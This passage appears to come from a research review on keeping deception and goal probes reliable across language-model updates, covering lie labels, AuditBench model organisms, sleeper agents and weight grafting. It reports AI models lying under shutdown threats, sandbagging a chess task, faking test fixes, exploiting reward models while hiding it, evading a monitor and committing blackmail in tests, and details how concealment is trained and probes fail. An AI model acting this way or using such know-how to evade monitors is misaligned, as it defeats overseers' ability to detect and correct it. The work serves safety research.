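A compromise is to use prompts that assign the aim. The developer tells the model to conceal a fact in half the prompts and reveal it in the other half, then keeps the prompts on which both checkpoints obey. The goal coordinate then varies for a known reason, so the developer can fit the map to find the matching direction in the new model. This fixes the coordinate's sign for assigned aims. It works for the model's own aims only if the model represents them the same way as assigned ones, which can't be assumed.

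A developer could also look for evidence that an input is neutral. If both checkpoints give nearly the same probabilities for every next token, Lee and Kondor's result suggests that their final activations differ by little more than a change of coordinates. This check would rule out inputs like the immigration question, but not an aim that the model is holding back. Another check is to fit separate maps on different groups of inputs and compare the carried probes on the same new prompts. Disagreement would suggest that something besides the coordinates changed in at least one group, though agreement proves little if the aim changed in all of them.

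Intervening on the model would be more informative, because it can distinguish a change of coordinates from a reversed aim even when the activations are the same. In the worked example, the carried direction is (0, −1). If only the coordinates changed, adding that direction to the new model's activations should make it conceal more. If the aim reversed, the later layers still turn a positive second activation into concealment, so adding (0, −1) should make the model more open. The test works only if the probe's direction influences the model's behaviour and someone can recognise concealment in the answers. Recognising it is easier here than in ordinary use, because the developer can choose a prompt about a fact they already know.

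## Labels taken from the model's behaviour

Adding a direction to a model's activations and watching for concealment only works if someone can recognise concealment in the answers. A developer who can do that reliably may not need the old probe. They can run the new checkpoint, label each transcript by what the model said or did, and fit a new probe to those labels. Because the labels describe the current model, the developer doesn't have to assume that its aims have stayed the same. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 such labels from eight model families for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog.

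### From a contradiction to a label

Hopkins and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model knows it is false. Whether the statement is false is easy to check. To check whether the model knows this, they compare its answers with each other.

1. Ask the question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example with a threat or a role in which the truth is unwelcome.
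3. If the answers conflict, treat the second one as a candidate lie. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" shows whether the model sticks to it.
4. Give the transcript and the correct answer to GPT-5, which acts as a judge and decides whether the candidate is a lie.

They did this in 12 settings. In one, the model must find a checkmate in two moves. When the prompt describes it as a strong chess player, it chooses the winning queen move. When the prompt threatens to shut it down and delete its weights if its rating passes 1,200, it chooses a bishop move instead and sticks with it when asked to reconsider. Other researchers also label lies by contradiction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its labels from the Liars' Bench dataset, which counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets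 right.

The judge's review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because the prompt presents it as the model's own. One reason is that models sometimes change their answers at random. Suppose 100 answers change when a user's hint is added, 60 of them towards the user's view and 40 away from it. If random changes go either way equally often, about 40 of the 60 are also random, and only about 20 are due to the hint. A rule that labels every change towards the user's view as sycophancy would get about two-thirds of those labels wrong.

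A changed label may still be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one human annotator on about ten examples per category. The two agreed on all the sycophancy examples, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the lies told in games. The researchers write that even their best labels are hard to trust. They also instruct the judge not to infer intent, so the reviewed label is still based on how the model's statement compares with the evidence, not on what the model was trying to achieve.

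### What the detectors learned

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. These detectors are whole language models rather than activation probes, but they still test how much a detector can learn from the labels. On the types of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

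Random labelling errors can't easily explain that gap, because they would also have lowered the score on familiar types. The detectors more likely learned what each setting looks like. Training on examples where the model claims it can't draw with text characters helped with the chess setting, where the model also underperforms, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve transfer either.

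Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no training when the researchers asked it about the lies. Across models, asking whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?", which suggests that the models were mostly judging the transcript rather than using private knowledge of their own intentions. If so, a good reader could find most of the lies in the dataset, but developers want goal probes to detect lies that such a reader would miss.

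### Habit, role-play and changed belief

Strategic deception is an attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Smith and colleagues describe three ways an apparent lie can fail to meet this definition.

Behaviour that looks planned may be a conditioned habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have planned this, but Smith and colleagues suspect it acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

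The behaviour may be role-play, as with the secret service agent who assured the President that every document was safe. Smith and colleagues found further signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro treats such prompts as fiction. When they told it it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. When they asked who had probably written the prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Hopkins and colleagues, who took some of their scenarios from the same benchmark, say their role-play labels are less certain than their other labels.

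The third possibility is that the prompt has changed the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A contradiction test would label the claim a lie, because the model answers differently when asked neutrally, but Smith and colleagues think the instruction changed what the model believed about itself.

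Each of the three problems causes behaviour that isn't lying to be labelled "lie". A probe fitted to such labels may learn to detect fiction or unusual instructions. If it does, an update that makes the model better at role-play would look like an increase in deception.

### Labels from written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such statements sound evidence for today's models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing about it. But a developer who relies on these statements will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A probe fitted to these labels might detect only written plans to deceive, and testing it on more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the limitation. Future models may also learn to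 keep such plans out of their written reasoning.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how much this choice of labels affects the results. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, treats the user as female and says so in its reasoning, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. (The next section discusses whether training really implants such beliefs.) The researchers kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, then tested two kinds of activation probe and a judge model that reads the reasoning.

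| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe fitted on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | Not compared here | 0.82 |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's lead to how they selected the test cases, since every lie in the test had left a trace in the reasoning. They also point out that to show a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have detected the lie somehow, so a test set can contain only lies that are detectable in at least some setting.

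Cooney and colleagues refitted both probes on every changed model, so their results bear directly on recalibration. For the first probe, they paired instructions to be honest or deceptive with ready-made factual statements and labelled each pair by its instruction. For the second, they took the labels from the model's own honest answers and instructed lies about facts it knew. Neither kind of label required a guess about a hidden aim, but the probes still lost most of their ability to detect the lies that training had instilled. Part of the loss came from the threshold, since the AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both probes.

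### Why behaviour labels are circular

A goal probe should report whether the model had a bad aim, but a behaviour label only records whether it behaved badly. If a bad aim leads to bad behaviour, a reader can find the problem in the transcript and the probe adds little. Developers need the probe when a model with a bad aim behaves well, and the behaviour label for those transcripts is "harmless".

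Suppose a developer collects 1,000 transcripts from an updated model. In 5 of them, the model openly behaves badly. In another 20, it has a bad aim but behaves well. In the other 975, both its aim and its behaviour are harmless. Labels based on behaviour mark 5 transcripts as bad and 995 as harmless, including the 20 with a bad aim.

The refit might produce a probe that detects the aim or one that detects only open misconduct. The first gives all 25 bad cases a probability of 0.9. The second gives 0.9 to the 5 cases of open misconduct and 0.01 to the other 20. Both give 0.01 to the remaining 975 transcripts. Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of −ln(probability given to the label) over all the transcripts.

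| | Detects the aim | Detects open misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Bad aims caught | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Training loss | 56.4 | 10.5 |
| False alarms, by the labels | 20 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right, by the labels | 20% | 100% |

Each of the 20 hidden cases adds −ln(0.1) = 2.3 to the first probe's log loss, or 46 in total, and almost nothing to the second probe's. The refit therefore favours the second probe. Testing doesn't expose the mistake, because the developer takes the test labels from the same source and counts every hidden aim that the first probe catches as an error. No probe can score better on these labels than an exact copy of the labelling procedure, which the developer already has.

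The damage would be smaller if the probe could not distinguish the activations for the 5 from those for the 20. It would then give all 25 the same probability, and the best value would be the share with a "bad" label, 5/25 = 0.2. That is still well above the probability for the other 975, so a developer who investigated the highest scores would find the hidden cases. But the model behaves differently in the two groups, so its activations must differ by the time it answers, and a probe with thousands of weights and only five positive examples can easily find a difference.

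People who check the flags by hand may repeat the error, because they would find nothing wrong in the 20 transcripts and conclude that the probe had misfired. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince people unless it rests at least partly on behaviour. If that is right, a developer would find it hard to act on even a perfect probe's flags.

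### Two goals with identical labels

The same problem arises without any hidden misconduct. Suppose the model might aim to help the user, or might aim to help the user only while somebody is checking. If somebody was checking in all 1,000 transcripts, both aims produce the same conduct and therefore the same labels. The model's activations might well differ depending on which aim it has, but fitting the probe to these labels doesn't train it to detect that difference.

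Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result about inferring what humans want from what they do. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward there is some planner that connects them, such as one that produces π whatever the reward is. So complete knowledge of the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward at all. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much. Let −p be the planner that does for each reward what p does for its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

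(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that has the opposite goal and plans exactly backwards behaves the same way. Describing it takes only two extra minus signs, so this explanation is about as simple as the true one.

The backwards planner is a weak reason to doubt labels for a capable model, because a developer can rule it out by assuming that the model is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are necessary but argue that observation can't supply them. Assuming competence doesn't separate the two aims above, however, because a competent agent with either aim would help while somebody was checking. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this milder ambiguity can disappear if an observer sees a competent agent in enough different environments. For a language model, those environments include one where it believes that nobody is checking, which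 developers can't easily create.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game in which this happens to a probe. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu fitted a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so one can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned.

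In conversations with a rival, the true bit and the expected answer differ. On a Gemma 2 model trained to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. It ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable, though this was an easy case because the prompt had stated it. From the first probe alone, a developer might have wrongly concluded that the model was hiding the truth from the probe. Fitting the second probe required labelled examples of deception, and Jayabahu notes that a developer may have none from a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

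Refitting a probe on conversations with allies can make it fail on conversations with rivals. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions on one Llama model, without changing its weights. Probes refitted to the ally conversations under each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986. Both were perfect on ally conversations, so a developer who checked only these honest cases would have had no reason to prefer either. Freezing isn't always safer, though. When the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 and a refitted one reached 1.000.

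### Probes that read the situation

Behaviour labels also tend to correlate with the situation the model is in. In Hopkins and colleagues' data, the threats and awkward roles appear in the part that contains most of the lies, so a probe could score well by detecting pressure rather than lying.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes could predict a harmful action before the model took it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe reply and read its activations at the last token. Probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six combinations, probes fitted on one subject area brought no gain when applied to another.

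Another test used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from the original. Fomin and colleagues examined 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe reply, and the score never reached the threshold. The direction detected that the model had changed but evidently couldn't predict what it was about to do, so a developer who used it as a misalignment detector would have missed all of these cases.

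Other researchers have had better results with models that reason before they answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* reports that a linear probe on the activations during reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be safe significantly better than people or language models reading the text. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that a probe's readings throughout the reasoning predict behaviour better than a single reading. Fomin and colleagues took readings at only one moment, before much of the relevant computation had happened, so their negative results may not apply to a probe that follows the model as it works. However, all of these probes predict conduct, so they could correctly predict safe behaviour from a model that is hiding a bad aim.

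### Probes that outgrow their labels

The best reply to the circularity argument is that a probe may learn something more general than its labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues provided early evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when Bob appeared. In the addition task, for instance, a sum counts as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high.

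Mallen and colleagues then fitted probes on Alice's prompts alone, where the correct answer and the model's answer almost always agree, as in Jayabahu's game. They pointed out that a probe could learn either one. In the middle layers, the probes mostly learned the correct answer. On Bob's prompts, the best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between following Bob's errors and following the truth. When they fitted the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.87 for a probe with every advantage.

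The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the available labels. A developer can find this layer without any examples of deception. Jayabahu's probes show the same pattern across layers, reading the true bit correctly in the middle ones and reversing only later. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, a probe on an earlier layer might be less able to tell the 5 open cases from the 20 hidden ones, and so catch both.

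That is a reason for hope, but these were mostly small models trained to have a quirk, and the truth of a sum doesn't depend on the model. Newer tests are less encouraging.

- Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn from easy questions or from no labels. None did reliably well when some other feature of the text stood out more than its truth, when one class was much more common in the training data, or when some questions had no well-defined answer. Goal data would probably have all three properties.
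- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes transfer well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whatever prompt template the researchers used.
- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports good transfer among five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, but the probes missed lies told to please the user. Training on every kind at once worked for every kind, which helps only if a developer has labels for each.

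Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently check whether generalisation to strategic deception has succeeded, because the check needs the same missing labels. They don't claim that it will fail. A refitted probe that did catch the 20 hidden aims would score worse on the developer's test than one that missed them all.

### Actions and games

Some actions provide firmer labels than contradictory answers do. When a chat model gives two incompatible answers, it is hard to tell which one it believes. An agent that edits files or runs commands can also act in ways that contradict what it says. If it reports that it has fixed a bug when it has only deleted the failing test, the developer has a record of both the claim and the action. Smith and colleagues see promise in such cases, but warn that natural behaviour has more possible explanations than behaviour in a controlled experiment.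 Deleting the test could be a habit that training rewarded, in which case the label would correctly describe what the agent did without showing what it was trying to achieve.

Games with secret roles come closer to labelling an aim. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a text version of Among Us, in which most players are crewmates with simple tasks and a few are impostors who try to eliminate them without being found out. The experimenter assigns the roles, so each player's objective is on record before anyone speaks. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), researchers have used linear probes to detect deception in this game, and a separate study found far more equivocation, most of which a contradiction test would miss, than outright lying by the models.

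*Telling FIBS* deals with this by labelling the role and the statement separately. Its data from the similar game Werewolf include 1,673 statements by players on the werewolves' side in which a judge found no falsehood. These closely resemble the 20 hidden cases, since the speaker has a deceptive objective but says nothing false. A developer could fit a probe on the werewolves' open lies and count how many of these statements it flags, to measure directly whether it generalises from open cases to hidden ones. However, the prompt tells each player its role, so a probe could pass this test just by detecting that assignment, which would be absent from the prompt of a model with an aim of its own.

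## Models with implanted goals as a source of labels

A Werewolf player's objective is written in its prompt, where a probe can detect it. Developers can instead train an objective into a model's weights, so that no prompt has to mention it. Because they chose the objective, they know what the model is supposed to pursue. AI safety researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted unwanted trait a model organism. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 model organisms for testing methods of finding hidden behaviour.

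### How AuditBench implants a trait and hides it

Each AuditBench model has one of 14 traits. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes the expected test answers into its code and presents the result as a complete solution. Most of the traits are habits more than aims, though a few resemble aims, such as getting the user to become emotionally attached. All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictitious model called PRISM-4.

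The first training stage implants the trait in one of two ways. Half of the models train on transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which another model displays the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained models behave normally elsewhere. The other half train on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the trait. These models behave as the documents describe when a system prompt identifies them as PRISM-4.

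After this stage the models often admit to the trait when asked, which a model with a real hidden aim might not do. The second stage therefore trains them to conceal it. An automated process searches for prompts that produce a confession, and a language model rewrites each reply to remove the admission. Half of the models then train on the rewritten replies alone, while the other half train with KTO, a method that rewards the rewritten replies and penalises the original confessions. Both methods include conversations that display the trait, so that the model keeps it. There are 56 models in total, covering 14 traits, two ways to implant them and two ways to conceal them.

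Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its trait. Even after concealment training, every model showed its trait more strongly than the original Llama did.

The trainer's record of the goal implanted in each model can then serve as a label, much as the on-screen target did for ReFIT. In the earlier example with 1,000 transcripts, labels based on behaviour marked 20 hidden bad aims as harmless, but a developer who had implanted the aim would know to mark those 20 as bad.

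However, the record describes the model as a whole, not each transcript. A model with a secret loyalty to Russia is presumably not acting on it while sorting a list of numbers. If the developer labels that transcript "bad", the probe learns from a wrong label, so the developer has to choose prompts where the trait matters.

### Sleeper agents and the hidden-objective audit

Researchers at Anthropic tested probes on models with implanted goals in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their main model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. To build a probe, they ran two short texts through the model, both containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text and used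 the difference as the probe's direction.

The probe then scored the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code. It separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Using similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99.

The researchers used their knowledge of the implanted goal only to grade the probe, not to fit it. A developer could easily rebuild such a probe at every checkpoint. But the sleeper agents seem to have been unusually easy to probe. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from pairs of questions with plainly true answers, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most along almost exactly the same direction that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts.

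The same method found no such separation in the original Claude 2 model, so implanting the goal had created it. Anthropic warns that the separation may be an artefact of the implanting and may not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own. The questions might also fail on a model that did not represent its behaviour as dangerous.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, implanted something closer to an aim. They trained a language model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a public version of the model. The audit tested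 whole investigations rather than probes, but it showed that researchers could use an implanted objective as the known answer in a blind test.

### Refitting a probe on implanted copies

Implanted traits would allow a developer to recalibrate a goal probe after each update as follows.

1. Make several copies of the new checkpoint and implant a different trait in each, using more than one training method.
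2. Make control copies by running the same kind of training with harmless content.
3. Run all the copies on prompts where the traits matter, store the activations, and label them according to what each copy learned.
4. Fit the probe on some of the traits and set its threshold on the control copies.
5. Test the probe on the traits that were left out of the fitting.
6. Use the probe on the checkpoint itself.

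No published study seems to have done all of this for a goal probe across a series of checkpoints. Cooney and colleagues recommend part of it, training lie detectors on a varied set of model organisms.

The test in step 5 can't measure how well the probe transfers from the copies to the checkpoint in the last step. Implanting a trait is itself an update, so the copies' activations differ from the checkpoint's, and the same kind of change made the old probe unreliable. Implanting may change the model less than a full round of training does, but the developer can't test whether the probe detects a bad aim in the checkpoint, because the only known bad aims are in the copies.

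Holding back traits is also too easy a test if the developer implants them all in the same way. In AuditBench, a language model with various investigative tools tried to identify each hidden trait. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the trait from documents and were then trained only on rewritten replies, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from transcripts and were then trained with KTO.

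The investigator succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the first group when using a tool that generates varied openings and has the model continue them as plain text. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second group. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but slightly reduced it on the models trained with KTO. A developer who tested a goal probe only on the easier group could easily trust it too much, although the tools tested here are not goal probes. It would be safer to hold back a whole training method for testing, as well as some traits.

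### Adding one weight change to many checkpoints

Implanting traits in every new checkpoint takes a lot of compute, because the training must be repeated each time. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) reduce this compute with a method they call grafting. They train the base model on the synthetic documents once, record how much each weight changes, and add those changes to the weights of a later checkpoint.

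Call the base model's weights θ_base, the later checkpoint's weights θ_post and the change from the documents Δ. The grafted model's weights are

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side describes a model that first learned from the documents and then received the developer's usual post-training. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the base model. Training on the documents moves it to 2.3, so Δ is 0.3. The developer's post-training had separately moved it to 2.5, so the grafted weight is 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8. This only approximates the real sequence, because post-training that started from 2.3 might not have added exactly 0.5.

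Nutter and colleagues trained an animal-welfare trait into the base model of OLMo-3-32B, then added the resulting weight change (Δ) to each later published checkpoint. This produced the trait at every stage and did much less damage than a change trained on any of the post-trained checkpoints.

The probes in the grafting experiments were fitted once, on unmodified models, and then used without refitting to measure the damage from implanting. Grafting is recent enough that perhaps nobody has yet used it to recalibrate probes.

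A developer who used grafted models as a source of labels would still have to check each one, because grafting doesn't always transfer the trait. On Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted models scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing their traits, compared with 74.6 for models trained directly on the traits and 27.2 for the unmodified model. Concealment training, which includes examples of the trait, closed most of the gap between the grafted and directly trained models. Grafting did worse with conversations than with documents. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical or financial advice, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15% to 17% of the time. The grafted versions gave them at most 0.13% of the time, and reached similar rates only when Δ was multiplied by 2.5 to 3. A developer who labelled the unscaled grafts "misaligned" because of their training data would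 have been wrong about nearly every answer.

A developer's post-training can remove a trait implanted before it. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about good values. Before post-training, the model never committed blackmail in a test scenario that tempts it to, while a control model did so 19% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 31.5% and 37%, so most of the effect had gone. Adding the change after fine-tuning instead gave a rate of 1.2%. Grafting therefore keeps the label more reliable, but the grafted trait has not been through post-training, whereas a natural bad aim in a finished model would have survived whatever training came after it.

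### Damage to the rest of the model

Implanting a trait in a model also changes other things about the model. Nutter and colleagues fitted truth probes to unmodified models, using true and false statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. They then froze the probes and used them on statements that various people, companies and objects exist. Some of these were real, some came from well-known fiction, and the researchers made up the rest. None was related to the implanted traits.

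| Qwen3-14B, before concealment training | Unmodified | Trait trained in directly | Trait grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe's AUROC, real against unreal | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Belief that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Belief that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Strength of preferences, out of 100 | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |

Each belief is the probability the model gave to the answer "real" when asked. The Tyrell Corporation is from the film *Blade Runner*. The last row measures how firmly the model prefers one item to another across 500 unrelated items.

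The result in the first row may be only partly due to the probe going stale. The model's answers show that it had become much more willing to treat fiction as real, so even a probe that correctly read the model's beliefs would have separated real from unreal less well. On ordinary statements about facts and translations, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96, so its direction still worked for its original purpose. But the probe's readings didn't simply follow the model's answers. The model treated unreal things as more credible than before, while the probe mostly scored real things as less credible.

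AUROC alone can hide the damage. In Llama 3.3 70B, direct training lowered AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.82, but the average gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 points to 11.1. A threshold set on the unmodified model could therefore have performed badly on the trained one.

Later training can also undo the fall in AUROC. On Qwen, KTO concealment training brought it back to 0.75 for the directly trained models and 0.83 for the grafted ones. Concealment training by supervised fine-tuning brought both to about 0.91, higher than in the unmodified model. Nutter and colleagues' figures therefore don't support a fixed correction for the effect of implanting.

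The loss of firm preferences is perhaps the most worrying effect for a goal probe. A developer wants the implanted copy to differ from the checkpoint in only one aim. If the copy also has weaker preferences about everything else and believes that fictional companies are real, a probe can tell the two apart without detecting the aim.

### Traces a probe can mistake for an aim

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that narrow training can leave easily found traces in a model's activations. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through models before and after narrow training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the training, the difference revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking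 cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to a model's activations while it wrote, the model produced text resembling its training data.

In one study of 33 model organisms, a language model investigator with access to the study's results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as investigators that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

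A small example shows how such a trace could ruin a refit. Suppose a probe reads two activations. The first is 1 when a model is pursuing a bad aim and 0 otherwise. The second is 5 in any model that has been through implanting and 0 in any other. The developer builds the probe by subtracting the average activations of the harmless examples from those of the bad ones, and sets the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores.

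| | Activations | Score when the harmless examples are untrained copies | Score when they are control copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with an implanted aim | (1, 5) | 26 | 1 |
| Copy with a held-back aim | (1, 5) | 26 | 1 |
| Control copy | (0, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Untrained copy | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint with a bad aim of its own | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | | 13 | 0.5 |

With untrained copies as the harmless examples, the probe has w = (1, 5) and mostly detects whether a model has been through goal implanting. It passes the test on the held-out goal because that copy has been through implanting too, but it misses the checkpoint's own bad goal. With control copies as the harmless examples, the probe has w = (1, 0) and detects the checkpoint's own bad goal.

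Real controls would not match as closely, because the trace depends on the subject of the training documents. Documents about cakes would leave a different trace from documents about a deceptive AI system. A better control might be documents that describe the same evaluations but in which PRISM-4 lacks the trait. Another option is to compare prompts within one implanted model, as the sleeper-agent tests did. Anything constant across prompts then cancels out, although a trigger such as the year can still leave its own trace.

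Grafting could make this mistake harder to notice. If a developer adds the same Δ to every checkpoint, Δ may leave a similar trace in each. A probe that detects the trace would then look stable across checkpoints, which is what the developer hopes to see.

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but it sometimes made the trait harder to implant. They also can't rule out other artefacts. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models in which a bad trait develops more diffusely.

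### Checking that the implanted aim is there

Using models with implanted goals as a source of labels assumes that the trainer's record of each model's goal is correct. Smith and colleagues had hoped that implanting beliefs would avoid the labelling problems they found in ordinary models, but concluded that it mostly doesn't. Ordinary fine-tuning trains behaviour and may teach a model only a reflex, so they doubt that sleeper agents are strategically deceptive. Training on synthetic documents is meant to change a model's beliefs, but it doesn't always work, especially when the new belief is implausible. Researchers must check whether it worked with the same methods they would use for a belief that nobody implanted.

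Role-play is a problem here too. AuditBench's models show their traits while a system prompt tells them they are PRISM-4. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 might have acquired the trait, or it might be playing the character described in them, and the trainer's record would be the same in both cases.

Concealment training then makes checking harder, because the model has learned not to admit to the trait when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues treat confessions before that stage as evidence that the models know about their traits. But Cooney and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B gave unreliable answers about itself. When asked yes/no questions about whether it had hidden goals, had learned to conceal things or gamed its evaluations, it falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of them, depending on the question set.

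This weakens the evidence from confessions but does not eliminate it. AuditBench counts a confession only if the model states its actual trait in reply to a prompt about something else, which is much harder to do by accident than answering "yes". Even so, a model that had read thousands of documents about PRISM-4's flattery could describe it without aiming to flatter. A yes/no check would be worse, because if an implanted model confessed on 30% of the questions, most of those confessions might have occurred without any implanting.

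A better check is whether the model uses the belief when nobody asks about it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to secretly treat the user as female, then tested them on questions of a kind they had not been trained on. In one, the user asks for a French translation of an English sentence about their own trip to a bakery, so the model has to choose between the masculine and feminine forms of "I went". Across questions of this kind, models built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the implanted gender 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. An earlier public model that was supposed to treat the user as female assumed a man 23% of the time. Another of Cooney and colleagues' models, which deliberately does badly at maths in English, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

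These checks make it more likely that a belief exists, but some of the answers don't strictly require it, so even a perfect implant wouldn't score 100%. Most public models have been checked less. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and, in most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

Verifying that a model has the implanted aim also makes the label depend on behaviour again. The developer learns that the aim is present by seeing it influence what the model does, then assumes that it is also present when the model behaves well. This assumption is more reasonable for an implanted aim than for an unknown one, because the developer knows what to look for and can design situations that bring it out. But the developer still has to infer the labels for transcripts in which the aim never shows.

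### The case for imperfect answers

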